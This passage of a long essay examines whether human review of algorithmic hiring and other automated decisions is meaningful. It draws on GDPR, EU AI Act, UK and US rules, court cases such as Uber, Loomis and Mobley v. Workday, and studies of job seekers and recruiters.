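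The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her interest against the company's.

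Applicant A's employer therefore couldn't satisfy the Court by sending her its three weights and the logistic formula. It might satisfy the Court by telling her that her probability was 0.52, that she needed 0.60, and that an average employment gap would have raised her probability to 0.73. These figures would help her check whether the employer had her record right. But the Court requires only an explanation of how the software used her data. It doesn't require the employer to give reasons for the rule, which Vredenburgh thinks people need in order to dispute it.

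### Why the rule rewards a nominal reviewer

Suppose Applicant A's employer wants to send its 850 rejections without triggering Article 22. If it admits that software makes the decisions, it must qualify for one of the exceptions, offer human intervention, and explain the logic to anyone who asks. If a recruiter reads all 850 files at five minutes each, the employer avoids these duties, but the reading takes her about 71 hours.

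The employer could instead have the recruiter click "confirm" on each rejection. At 1.2 seconds a click, she would finish in 17 minutes. Under the guidance, this doesn't count as human involvement, but someone would have to discover it. Applicant A sees only a letter saying that the recruitment team has considered her application. If she asks about the model, the employer can reply that a person decided and that it owes her no explanation under these rules.

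The second problem arises even when employers are honest. If a recruiter really studies the file, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant loses the rights that come with it. The law thus largely treats human review as a substitute for explanation. But a conscientious recruiter may still reject Applicant A for a mistaken reason, and Article 22 would then usually not guarantee her a chance to respond.

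### Newer rules in the EU and Britain

The EU's AI Act avoids much of this problem because it also covers software that only assists people. It classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override it. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants when the software makes or helps make decisions about them.

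Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer must still provide these explanations when a recruiter is involved in the decision. A vague explanation might satisfy the article, such as "the software compared your CV with the advertisement, and we considered its rating alongside your experience", but courts will have to decide whether it does.

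The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet protect job applicants. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for software used in areas such as hiring. Negotiators agreed on the new dates in May, and Digital Policy Alert lists the duty to inform people among the provisions affected. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

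Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't explicitly require a person to look at each decision, so an employer might comply while its recruiter reads only the shortlist. Asking reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias may achieve little, since warning recruiters and bankers about a discriminatory AI didn't make them less likely to follow it.

Britain has moved away from a ban on fully automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make them, with stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling determined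 the result.

Putting "meaningful" into the statute makes it harder to defend human review in which a recruiter only clicks to approve the software's decision. Relaxing the ban may also make employers more honest, since those that can lawfully automate decisions have less reason to falsely claim that a person reviewed them. But it shifts the burden to applicants, who have to notice the automated decision and complain. The ICO found that many employers probably rely on automated decisions without realising it, which suggests that some applicants won't be told they can complain.

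### American rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. California has two relevant sets of rules. One set, civil rights regulations in force since October 2025, confirms that employers can be liable for discrimination by automated systems and requires them to keep related records for four years. It doesn't require a human reviewer or an explanation.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR, though businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody does this, the business must give notice and, on request, explain the logic and how it used the output. It may also have to offer an opt-out, with exceptions for some hiring tools.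 A business whose recruiter meets the definition has none of these duties under the regulations, which encourages real review but lets it replace an explanation.

Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that were a substantial factor in a decision, even if a person made the final choice. It would have given rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. But the state postponed the law to June 2026 and has since moved to replace it with a narrower one from January 2027, so the original provisions don't show what applicants can demand today.

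New York City has enforced its hiring law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates in advance. They don't have to provide a human reviewer or give reasons for their decisions. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because outsiders can't see which tools an employer uses or how much weight it gives them.

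| Rule | State in November 2026 | Reviewer with authority | Reviewer's access to the model's logic | Reasons for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force, changes under negotiation | Yes, if review is to count | Not specified | Explanation of the logic, if fully automated |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | High-risk duties due December 2027 | Yes | Must be able to interpret the output | Role of the software and main elements of the decision |
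| UK data protection law | In force | On request, if fully automated | Not specified | Information about the decision, if fully automated |
| California privacy regulations | Duties due January 2027 | Yes, if review is to count | Must know how to interpret the output | Logic and outcome, if no qualifying reviewer |
| California civil rights regulations | In force | No | No | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Postponed, then up for replacement | On appeal, where feasible | Not specified | Principal reasons |
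| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force | No | No | No |

None of these rules clearly entitles a reviewer to see the model's feature weights or objective. That may not matter much for correcting one applicant's record, and the apartment-pricing experiments suggest that seeing weights can even distract people from errors. It matters more when the applicant disputes a weight or the objective, because she then needs to reach the model's owner, and most of these rules give her access only to someone at the organisation that rejected her.

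In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them, whether a model or a bank manager made the decision. Adding a nominal reviewer doesn't change this obligation.

### Reviewers who confirmed what the software had decided

Rulings and investigations show how some of these arrangements worked in practice, but not how often they fail, because cases reach courts and newspapers when someone believes a decision went wrong and can find out enough to complain. Successful review rarely leads to a lawsuit, and many failures don't either, since an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has little reason to sue. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026), in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, discuss two recent court rulings on hiring which show that even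 when an applicant sues, the employer can defeat the claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber's software had detected signs of fraud, and the company said that specialist staff in Kraków had investigated. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the staff had, and the staff hadn't spoken to the drivers before deciding.

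The judges expected Uber to prove that its human review was real, which matters because a driver can't know what happened in an office in another country. Their finding entitled the drivers to an explanation of the decisions, but it did not establish that they were innocent of fraud. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply properly.

In a parallel case, the appeal court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which could affect the work it offered drivers. The court didn't accept trade secrecy as a sufficient reason to refuse. The published accounts of these cases don't give review times or override rates.

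ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna used software to compare diagnoses with the tests and treatments it covered for them. When a claim didn't match, the software passed it to a company doctor to deny. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

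These figures come from journalists, not a court. Cigna disputed the account and said the process applied to relatively low-cost tests and procedures and helped it pay doctors faster. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care. Patients have since sued. If the timings are right, the doctors weren't reading patients' records. Their decisions might often have been correct anyway, because simple rules can determine whether a policy covers a test for a given diagnosis. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case can't notice that the diagnosis code is wrong or that the patient had an unusual reason for the test.

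From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on 24 items of information from a computer-based interview. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile were eligible for very little. Staff could change the profile if they disagreed. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found from official figures that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

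AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, attributed the low override rate to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the software was objective. The rate alone doesn't prove that staff failed, since they would also rarely override software that was nearly always right. Unemployed people weren't told how the interview was scored, so they could hardly point out a mistake. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because the government had specified the data it used in a regulation, when the constitution required a statute. No court decided whether the staff's review was meaningful, and the government abandoned profiling in 2019.

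### Officials who couldn't check a score

The Houston school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software it treated as a trade secret. Administrators could use low scores as grounds for ending a teacher's employment, but neither they nor the teachers could reproduce the scores to check them.

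The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed one of its claims to go to trial. He concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct, and so might lose their jobs by mistake without a fair procedure. The district accepted that errors in data or code could produce wrong scores, but it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake it found, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. Applicant A would face the same obstacle if she disputed a weight.

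The judge rejected the union's other main claims, including its argument that the scores were too irrational to use for judging teachers. He treated the right to check a score as separate from whether the method was any good, and he didn't find that any particular score was wrong. The parties settled that October, before a trial, and the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores couldn't be verified.

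A hearing would have achieved little for these teachers, because even a sympathetic official who overruled the score couldn't have told them whether it was right. The ruling rests on the constitutional protection of public employees, so a rejected applicant to a private company couldn't make the same argument.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched hiring case concerns Workday, an American company whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In his complaint, he describes one rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests automation, although a simple rule written by the employer could also have produced the rejection.

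In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could sue Workday as an agent of the employers, on the theory that they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those alleging disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantaged some groups, whether or not anyone intended it (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims.

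The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed them to do so for the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the applicants asked for class status covering age, sex, disability and race, arguing that the case was too costly and complex to bring individually. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the existing age group.

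The applicants argue that Workday's tools rely on past hiring data and apply the same screening logic across employers, lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If so, a court could decide for all the applicants at once whether the tools disadvantage certain groups. Workday replies that the applicants can't show that employers used the tools on them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). Workday also says that two different companies built the three tools in dispute, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them, according to Bot Mutiny.

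Workday's defence depends heavily on human review. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and told The Spokesman-Review that customers keep full control of hiring. This may be true in law and still leave applicants with nobody to answer them, because a recruiter at one employer can't change Workday's model and Workday says it didn't reject anyone. To stay in the group suing over age discrimination, an applicant must also show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened her, which she normally can't see.

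No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Reports of the case also don't include figures on how often recruiters opened the files of people the tools ranked low, or how often they advanced those people. Such figures would be better evidence than either side's description of whether recruiters or the tools were making the decisions. Even if the applicants win, Mobley may not learn why any employer turned him down, because a disparate impact claim concerns patterns across groups.

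### Courts that relied on a judge's discretion

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a criminal case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated a human decision-maker as the answer to doubts about software, much as Workday does. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after seeing reports from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker kept the calculation secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores and that the use of statistics about other people had denied him an individual sentence.

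In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of a COMPAS risk assessment in his sentencing. The court said that he had seen his answers and scores, and that outside studies had tested the tool. It allowed sentencing judges to use COMPAS as long as it wasn't the determinative factor and the report came with a written warning about its limitations. The court relied on judges to disagree with the scores where appropriate.

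Relying on a judge's discretion is not enough, because he can give a score less weight but can't remove a dubious input from a calculation he hasn't seen. COMPAS assessments can draw on a defendant's school grades and on how hard he finds it to get a job paying more than the minimum wage. If it is unfair to lengthen someone's sentence because he did badly at school, the solution is to keep that information out of the score. Human supervision can help an organisation use a tool properly only if the tool is suitable in the first place.

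Green also finds a contradiction in the ruling. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use them if they are acceptable only when they change nothing. The court could reply that a score may properly confirm a conclusion or add a little weight to it. But defendants and appeal courts cannot easily tell whether a score did more than that, since judges may not know themselves.

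### Green's criticisms and the case for keeping the duties

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", and none defines the word precisely. The sample isn't representative because ten of the documents concern controversial American risk assessment tools that he chose deliberately.

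Green first criticises these policies for expecting people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably. Banning "solely" automated decisions affects few of the government uses that cause public concern, because an official usually makes the final decision already. Officials with discretion often override good advice and follow bad advice. Many policies recommend explaining the software's advice, but explanations can make people trust it more when it is wrong. Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that review isn't meaningful, but Green objects that encouraging overrides doesn't make them correct. For example, Polish job centres could raise their override rate from 0.58% to 20% by having staff change profiles at random.

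The second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable and shift blame to junior staff. Green describes how Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a second opinion when critics pointed out its limits.

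The second criticism seems stronger than the first, and several of the cases above fit it, including Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions. The first is harder to accept in full. Most of Green's evidence is about whether people improve predictions, and he mentions an exception, the Allegheny County hotline workers, who overrode many wrong scores. The later trial with child-protection teams found fewer injuries among children when workers could combine a score with their own knowledge. Neither study involved someone confirming results in bulk, so they don't support the kind of review Cigna's doctors reportedly carried out.

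Abolishing duties of human review would also take protections away from the people affected. The Uber drivers obtained an order for an explanation because symbolic review did not meet the standard in Article 22. With a right to human intervention, Applicant A can tell somebody about the parent she nursed, and the right to contest obliges that person to respond in some way. Without these duties, organisations might keep using weak software and just stop paying reviewers. Green himself doesn't want governments to rely on algorithms alone, and would make agencies justify a tool publicly before adopting it.

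His criticisms apply most strongly to laws that exempt employers from other duties when a person reviews the decision. Legislators could keep human review but end the exemption. An employer would then owe Applicant A the same explanation whether a recruiter had spent five minutes on her file, 1.2 seconds, or no time at all, and would have no legal reason to pay someone just to click "confirm".

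## What applicants and reviewers say

Job seekers want the explanations that such a law would guarantee, but when they choose between hiring systems, they give about twice as much weight to having a person decide. Interviews with recruiters suggest that the person deciding may have less influence than they think.

### What job seekers choose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two options described by the same list of features and the researchers set each feature at random. Hiring systems that offer an appeal, for example, are therefore otherwise the same on average as those that don't. If people choose the systems with an appeal more often than chance would explain, the appeal is the reason.

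The 1,919 participants were Americans looking for work, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three-quarters said AI had assessed them before. Each participant compared eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system in each pair they would rather face. The systems differed in who made the decision and in what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also differed in whether they offered a "meaningful explanation", a human assessment from the start (an opt-out), a human re-review after rejection (an appeal) or an independent bias audit.

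One pair was a choice between two systems that both offered the opt-out and the appeal but had no audit. In System A, AI decided alone, gave no explanation, and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, a person decided after seeing the AI's suggestions, and applicants got an explanation, but the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants.

Across all the pairs, people chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without one, so offering an appeal raised the share chosen by 15.6 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how much each effect changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%.

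| Change to the system | Effect on how often people chose it (points) | Change in that effect as errors rose (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides, instead of AI alone | +27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 | – |

On average, people valued having a human decision-maker about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. An average doesn't show what a majority would choose, and a few people with strong views can affect it.

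The figure of 27.2 combines two arrangements that are very different for someone like Applicant A. In one, AI makes suggestions and a person decides on everyone. In the other, AI screens applicants first and a person decides only among those who pass. The first was worth 28.7 points and the second 25.7, so job seekers gave a reviewer who sees only the shortlist about 90% of the credit they gave one who can see every file. The difference didn't grow when the system made more mistakes, although it would matter most then. An employer could apparently gain most of the goodwill that comes with human review without anyone reading the files its software rejects.

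### Whether people want review only to catch mistakes

Wang and colleagues asked why people value these features. If people want an appeal only because it corrects errors, they should want it more when there are more errors.

As a rough calculation, if an appeal reversed half of all wrongful rejections, it would save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at an error rate of 10%, and 15 at a rate of 30%. In the experiment, each percentage-point reduction in the error rate was worth about 1.4 points. An appeal valued only for its corrections would therefore be worth about 7 points in the first case and 21 in the second, but it was worth about 15 in both.

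The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any change smaller than 5 points as negligible. The likely range for the appeal was −2.0 to +2.2 points, and the opt-out and the audit also stayed within the limit. Human involvement did not stay within the limit, but its value fell as errors rose, the opposite of what the error-correction theory predicts. That fall disappears under a different standard statistical model, so it may not mean much.

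This is good evidence against the idea that job seekers value an appeal only for the mistakes they expect it to fix, but weaker evidence that they value procedure for its own sake. Wang and colleagues point out that people may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested. Participants may also have rushed, since, judging by their pay, they spent about five minutes on the whole survey. Someone in a hurry might just count the attractive features in each option, and each feature would then be worth about the same at every error rate, whatever the person's reasons for wanting it.

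The experiment also presented every feature as requiring nothing from applicants and didn't specify how good it would be. Real appeals take time and effort and often fail. The word "meaningful" implied a good explanation, but many employers would send a vague one. The results therefore can't show how much applicants would value the explanations and appeals they are likely to get. They also don't settle what employers owe applicants, since the arguments for giving reasons don't depend on how much applicants value them.

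### What people think a human decider adds

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let property to tourists. They asked for their views on a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not put into use, to help officials find illegal holiday rentals. They then tested the main themes from the interviews in an experiment with 223 people.

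Of the 21 people interviewed, 19 judged how capable the decision-maker was by whether a machine decided alone or with a person. Many liked the idea of software doing the first sift, but eight said officials could correct its mistakes. Six said software couldn't take account of context or let an owner argue her case. Twenty wanted the decision to rest on relevant facts and to name the rule the owner had broken. One asked how a 35-square-metre flat and a neighbour's complaint could prove that he was letting it illegally. Applicant A has a similar complaint about her employment gap, since the employer can show that the gap is a predictor but not that it is a fault.

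Each participant in the experiment read about one version of the system. In some versions the software decided alone, and in others an official looked at its output and decided using her own judgement. The software either calculated a probability or checked a set of conditions, using either public records or camera footage. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (roughly, its goodwill towards the owner) and integrity, each from −3 to 3.

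Adding the official raised ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence, although the researchers hadn't planned the integrity test in advance. People also considered the process fairer when they thought the decision-maker was more able and had more integrity. Even with the official, the average benevolence rating was below the midpoint, at −0.49, compared with −1.68 for the software alone.

Using conditions rather than probabilities made no clear difference to the software's perceived integrity, which is surprising given what the interviewees had said. The experiment may not have tested what the interviewees wanted. Its conditions were signs that a flat might be an illegal rental, and software can check for those signs without telling an owner which rule she broke.

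Two earlier studies, including one by Yurrita, found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and automation with a human supervisor. In those studies, the person supervised the software's decisions, while in this one the official made the decision herself. Yurrita and colleagues think this may explain the different results. If so, people give credit for a person who makes the decision but little for one who only supervises. But participants knew the official's role only from a description, which said that she used her own judgement. An employer whose recruiter confirms rejections without reading them could describe the recruiter's job in the same words.

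Only three of the 21 interviewees asked what part people had played in building the system or choosing its training data. Most thought of human intervention as someone correcting errors at the end.

### What people expect an appeal to do

Organisations seem to think about human review in a similar way. In 2019, the Australian government asked for comments on a set of ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed this principle or related ideas such as appeals and compensation. The submissions came from companies, universities, public bodies, campaign groups and individuals.

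Most submissions proposed existing procedures for challenging human decisions, such as internal complaints, an ombudsman or the courts, and many stressed that a person should do the reviewing. Lyons and colleagues observe that few addressed whether these procedures, including human review, would suit decisions made with algorithms. The procedures were designed to deal with human mistakes and prejudices. Among the exceptions, Deakin University suggested that challenging an algorithm's design might require new institutions, and National Australia Bank warned that a person who remade a decision could introduce bias and give results nobody could reproduce.

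The observation is useful but imprecise, since Lyons and colleagues don't say how many "few" is. The government had invited comments on the principles in general, so some organisations may have had doubts about human review that they didn't mention. The submissions also came mostly from universities and businesses, and offer little evidence of what people affected by such decisions would want.

Lyons and colleagues also ask what a human reviewer would review. She could check the input data, but it is unclear whether she should also examine how the algorithm works or make a new decision. If she makes a new decision, somebody has to say which rules she should follow and whether she may look at the algorithm's result. An employer that promises Applicant A "human review" without answering these questions hasn't told her or the recruiter what to expect.

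Their main example is the Australian welfare system that Vredenburgh also discusses. People accused of being overpaid could challenge their debts before a tribunal, and some won on grounds that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using the system. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund people only after a class action. Many of those affected had never appealed.

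### What recruiters see, change and write down

The best recent evidence from reviewers is *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), which is based on interviews with 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. All had used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in hiring. Most said that they made the decisions ("I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one) and that AI only helped with minor tasks.

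The recruiters' accounts of their work were less reassuring. One who filtered candidates with an internal tool said that she didn't need to double-check the ones it removed. Another said that she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates her AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent followed her instructions. She may have had the authority a manager has over an assistant, but that doesn't mean that anyone considered the other 85% of candidates.

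Recruiters mostly saw finished results, such as a summary, a shortlist or a score. One asked ChatGPT what percentage of a job description each CV matched, and called the answer a helpful tip. Like Jobindex's matching score, this percentage can't be traced to any weight. No recruiter quoted by Surati and colleagues describes seeing how the software reached a result.

In another respect, these recruiters had more control than someone who can only override a score, because they wrote the instructions themselves and could change the questions and the rubric. They didn't always use that control; a director of recruitment said his team had adopted an AI-written rubric without checking it. One item had nothing to do with the job, and his staff noticed it only when they wondered whether they should have asked candidates about it. If software writes a criterion and nobody reads it, the criterion loses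 its advantage over a weight.

Recruiters also had limited say over whether to use AI. Several described pressure from managers, and one company planned to make using more AI a corporate goal.

Surati and colleagues show how AI-generated text gets into applicants' files, though they don't report the reasons recruiters record for rejections. One recruiter asked software to summarise a candidate's experience with large clients and put the answer in the candidate's scorecard. Another passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager, and said that people very rarely went back to the transcript. A detailed scorecard may therefore look like a recruiter's own assessment when it isn't. If an interview summary leaves out Applicant A's explanation of her employment gap, the hiring manager probably won't know about it.

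Some recruiters reacted to AI by relying more on instinct. Because applicants can use AI to tailor their CVs, they had become suspicious of CVs that matched the job too well. One treated words in bold type as a warning sign. Others used "vibe checks" or a sense of who would fit the company's culture, and one admitted that this left a lot of room for bias. These recruiters are exercising independent judgement, but applicants can't easily challenge their reasons. Applicant A could prove that she had renewed a licence, but she would struggle to prove that a neat CV was her own work, even if someone told her that this was the problem.

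The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three found in other ways. Three interviewees withheld details because of company policy, and all described their work from memory. Measurements of reviewers' behavior show that some depart from the software's recommendations quite often. The interviews are more useful for showing how a recruiter can sincerely feel in charge while software shapes most of what she reads.

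Lack of time probably explains some of this. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a half-day workshop with 30 recruiters, personnel staff and policy-makers, who said that recruiters usually make decisions under time pressure and have little chance to review candidates in detail. They also said that recruiters often ask the business to change a job's requirements, and refine the criteria as they talk to candidates. So recruiters can sometimes question the employer's criteria, even if they can't question the model. Participants also discussed a tool that listed candidates separately when the model's assessment of them was uncertain, and one warned that recruiters might mistake this uncertainty for a weakness in the candidate.

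### What applicants do and what they know

People's stated views on AI in hiring are a poor guide to what they will tolerate. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet the job seekers in their own experiment were, on average, slightly more inclined than not to apply to such employers, even though they tended to doubt the practice's legitimacy. People who need work can't always be selective, so an employer can't infer from a large number of applications that applicants accept how it screens them.

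Applicants' behaviour can be hard to interpret too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which a firm randomly assigned 53,660 applications to a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters made the decisions in both groups. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Evidently, too few applicants dropped out to cancel these gains. But more people may have started work simply because more received offers, and the experiment didn't test how applicants would react to AI making the decision.

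A process can also feel fair when nobody has given reasons for the result. Wang and colleagues cite 1990 research by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, which found that people judge a procedure fairer if they have a say, even when it comes too late to change the decision. An employer could invite Applicant A to explain her employment gap after filling the job. She might well feel better treated, but the review would fail the test for reason-giving because her answer couldn't have changed anything. An employer therefore can't use satisfaction surveys to check whether its review passes that test.

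Applicants in real hiring rarely have the information that the experiments gave participants, such as the error rate and who makes the decision. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of recorded interviews conducted by AI, six of the applicants interviewed said that employers had sometimes given them only practical instructions, such as checking their internet connection, without explaining the format or what they would assess. Applicants were unsure whether their facial expressions or eye contact counted. If asked whether their rejection was fair, applicants like these would have to guess how the decision had been made.

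## Designing a review and testing whether it works

Applicants who don't know how an employer decided can't tell whether its human review works, and recruiters may sincerely overestimate their own part in the decision. To find out whether the review works, an employer has to work out what its reviewers need, provide it, and then test them. Researchers and regulators have published plenty of advice on designing a review but much less on testing one.

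### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees software effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

The recruiter who reviews Applicant A's rejection has causal power if she can reverse it. A button that has no effect on the result gives her only a "pseudo-option". She has epistemic access if she knows enough to see what is wrong and what would fix it, so she needs the CV as well as the score. She has self-control if she can choose an action and carry it out. She lacks it if the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Her intentions are fitting if she wants to protect applicants from harm as well as clear the queue.

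What a reviewer needs depends on the setting. For software that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the reviewer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

These conditions are a definition rather than an empirical finding. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives them some indirect support. In its experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This result is about how overseers feel, and doesn't show that a real choice makes them better at spotting errors.

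Gaube and colleagues build on the same conditions by breaking them into smaller parts, which helps an employer find out why a review failed. If the recruiter doesn't take into account the temporary contract on Applicant A's CV, her screen may have shown only the score. Or she may have had the CV but not noticed the contract, or noticed it and wrongly assumed that temporary work doesn't count. Showing her the CV solves only the first problem. Even if she understands the mistake, she may lack the permission or time to correct it.

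Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer deal with individual results, those in the systemic layer watch how the software performs over many cases, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. In their hiring example, the hiring manager, technician and compliance officer described earlier fill these respective roles.

The hiring manager in the example has to fill jobs quickly and also check that the software treats applicants fairly. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair result is to interview somebody who looks less suitable. Sterz and colleagues warn about this kind of conflict. The example also makes nobody responsible for asking whether the fit score measures the right thing, and it gives applicants no way to respond to a rejection.

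That omission follows from the purpose of both frameworks, which is to assess oversight by how much it reduces risk or harm. A recruiter could satisfy them by correcting many errors without giving applicants reasons they could respond to.

### Which measures researchers have tested

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most work on oversight as either artificial checking tasks or high-level argument. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the EDPS's paper on human oversight, relies on a similar mixture of experiments and argument. It recommends stable contracts, enough time, training, clear screens, second reviewers, audits and feedback from the people affected, but cites experiments for only some of these.

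Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the software's answer is among the best-supported review designs. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm, although Sterz and colleagues note that people like such systems less. In hiring, a recruiter who receives only rejected files knows the software rejected them even if her screen hides the score, so the employer would have to mix in some files that the software advanced.

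Some evidence also supports training. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced system failures during training showed less automation bias. Green cites other research showing that training can't eliminate it.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. The EDPS recommends them, but it also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with software recommendations. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation.

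Other proposals concern the reviewer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on design workshops and work psychology to recommend stimulating work with some autonomy. This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show whether people then catch more errors. Sterz and colleagues point out that making reviewers accountable can backfire. If a recruiter has to file a report whenever she overrides the software, she may let a bad result stand. An employer could avoid this by requiring a reason of the same length whether she agrees with the software or overrides it.

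| Measure | Tested or proposed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power to override | Tested | Made predictions slightly worse when reviewers had no extra facts |
| Facts the model lacks | Studied at work | Helped hotline workers spot scores that were too low |
| Judging before seeing the score | Tested | Helped in experiments outside hiring |
| Practice with system failures | Tested | Reduces automation bias but doesn't end it |
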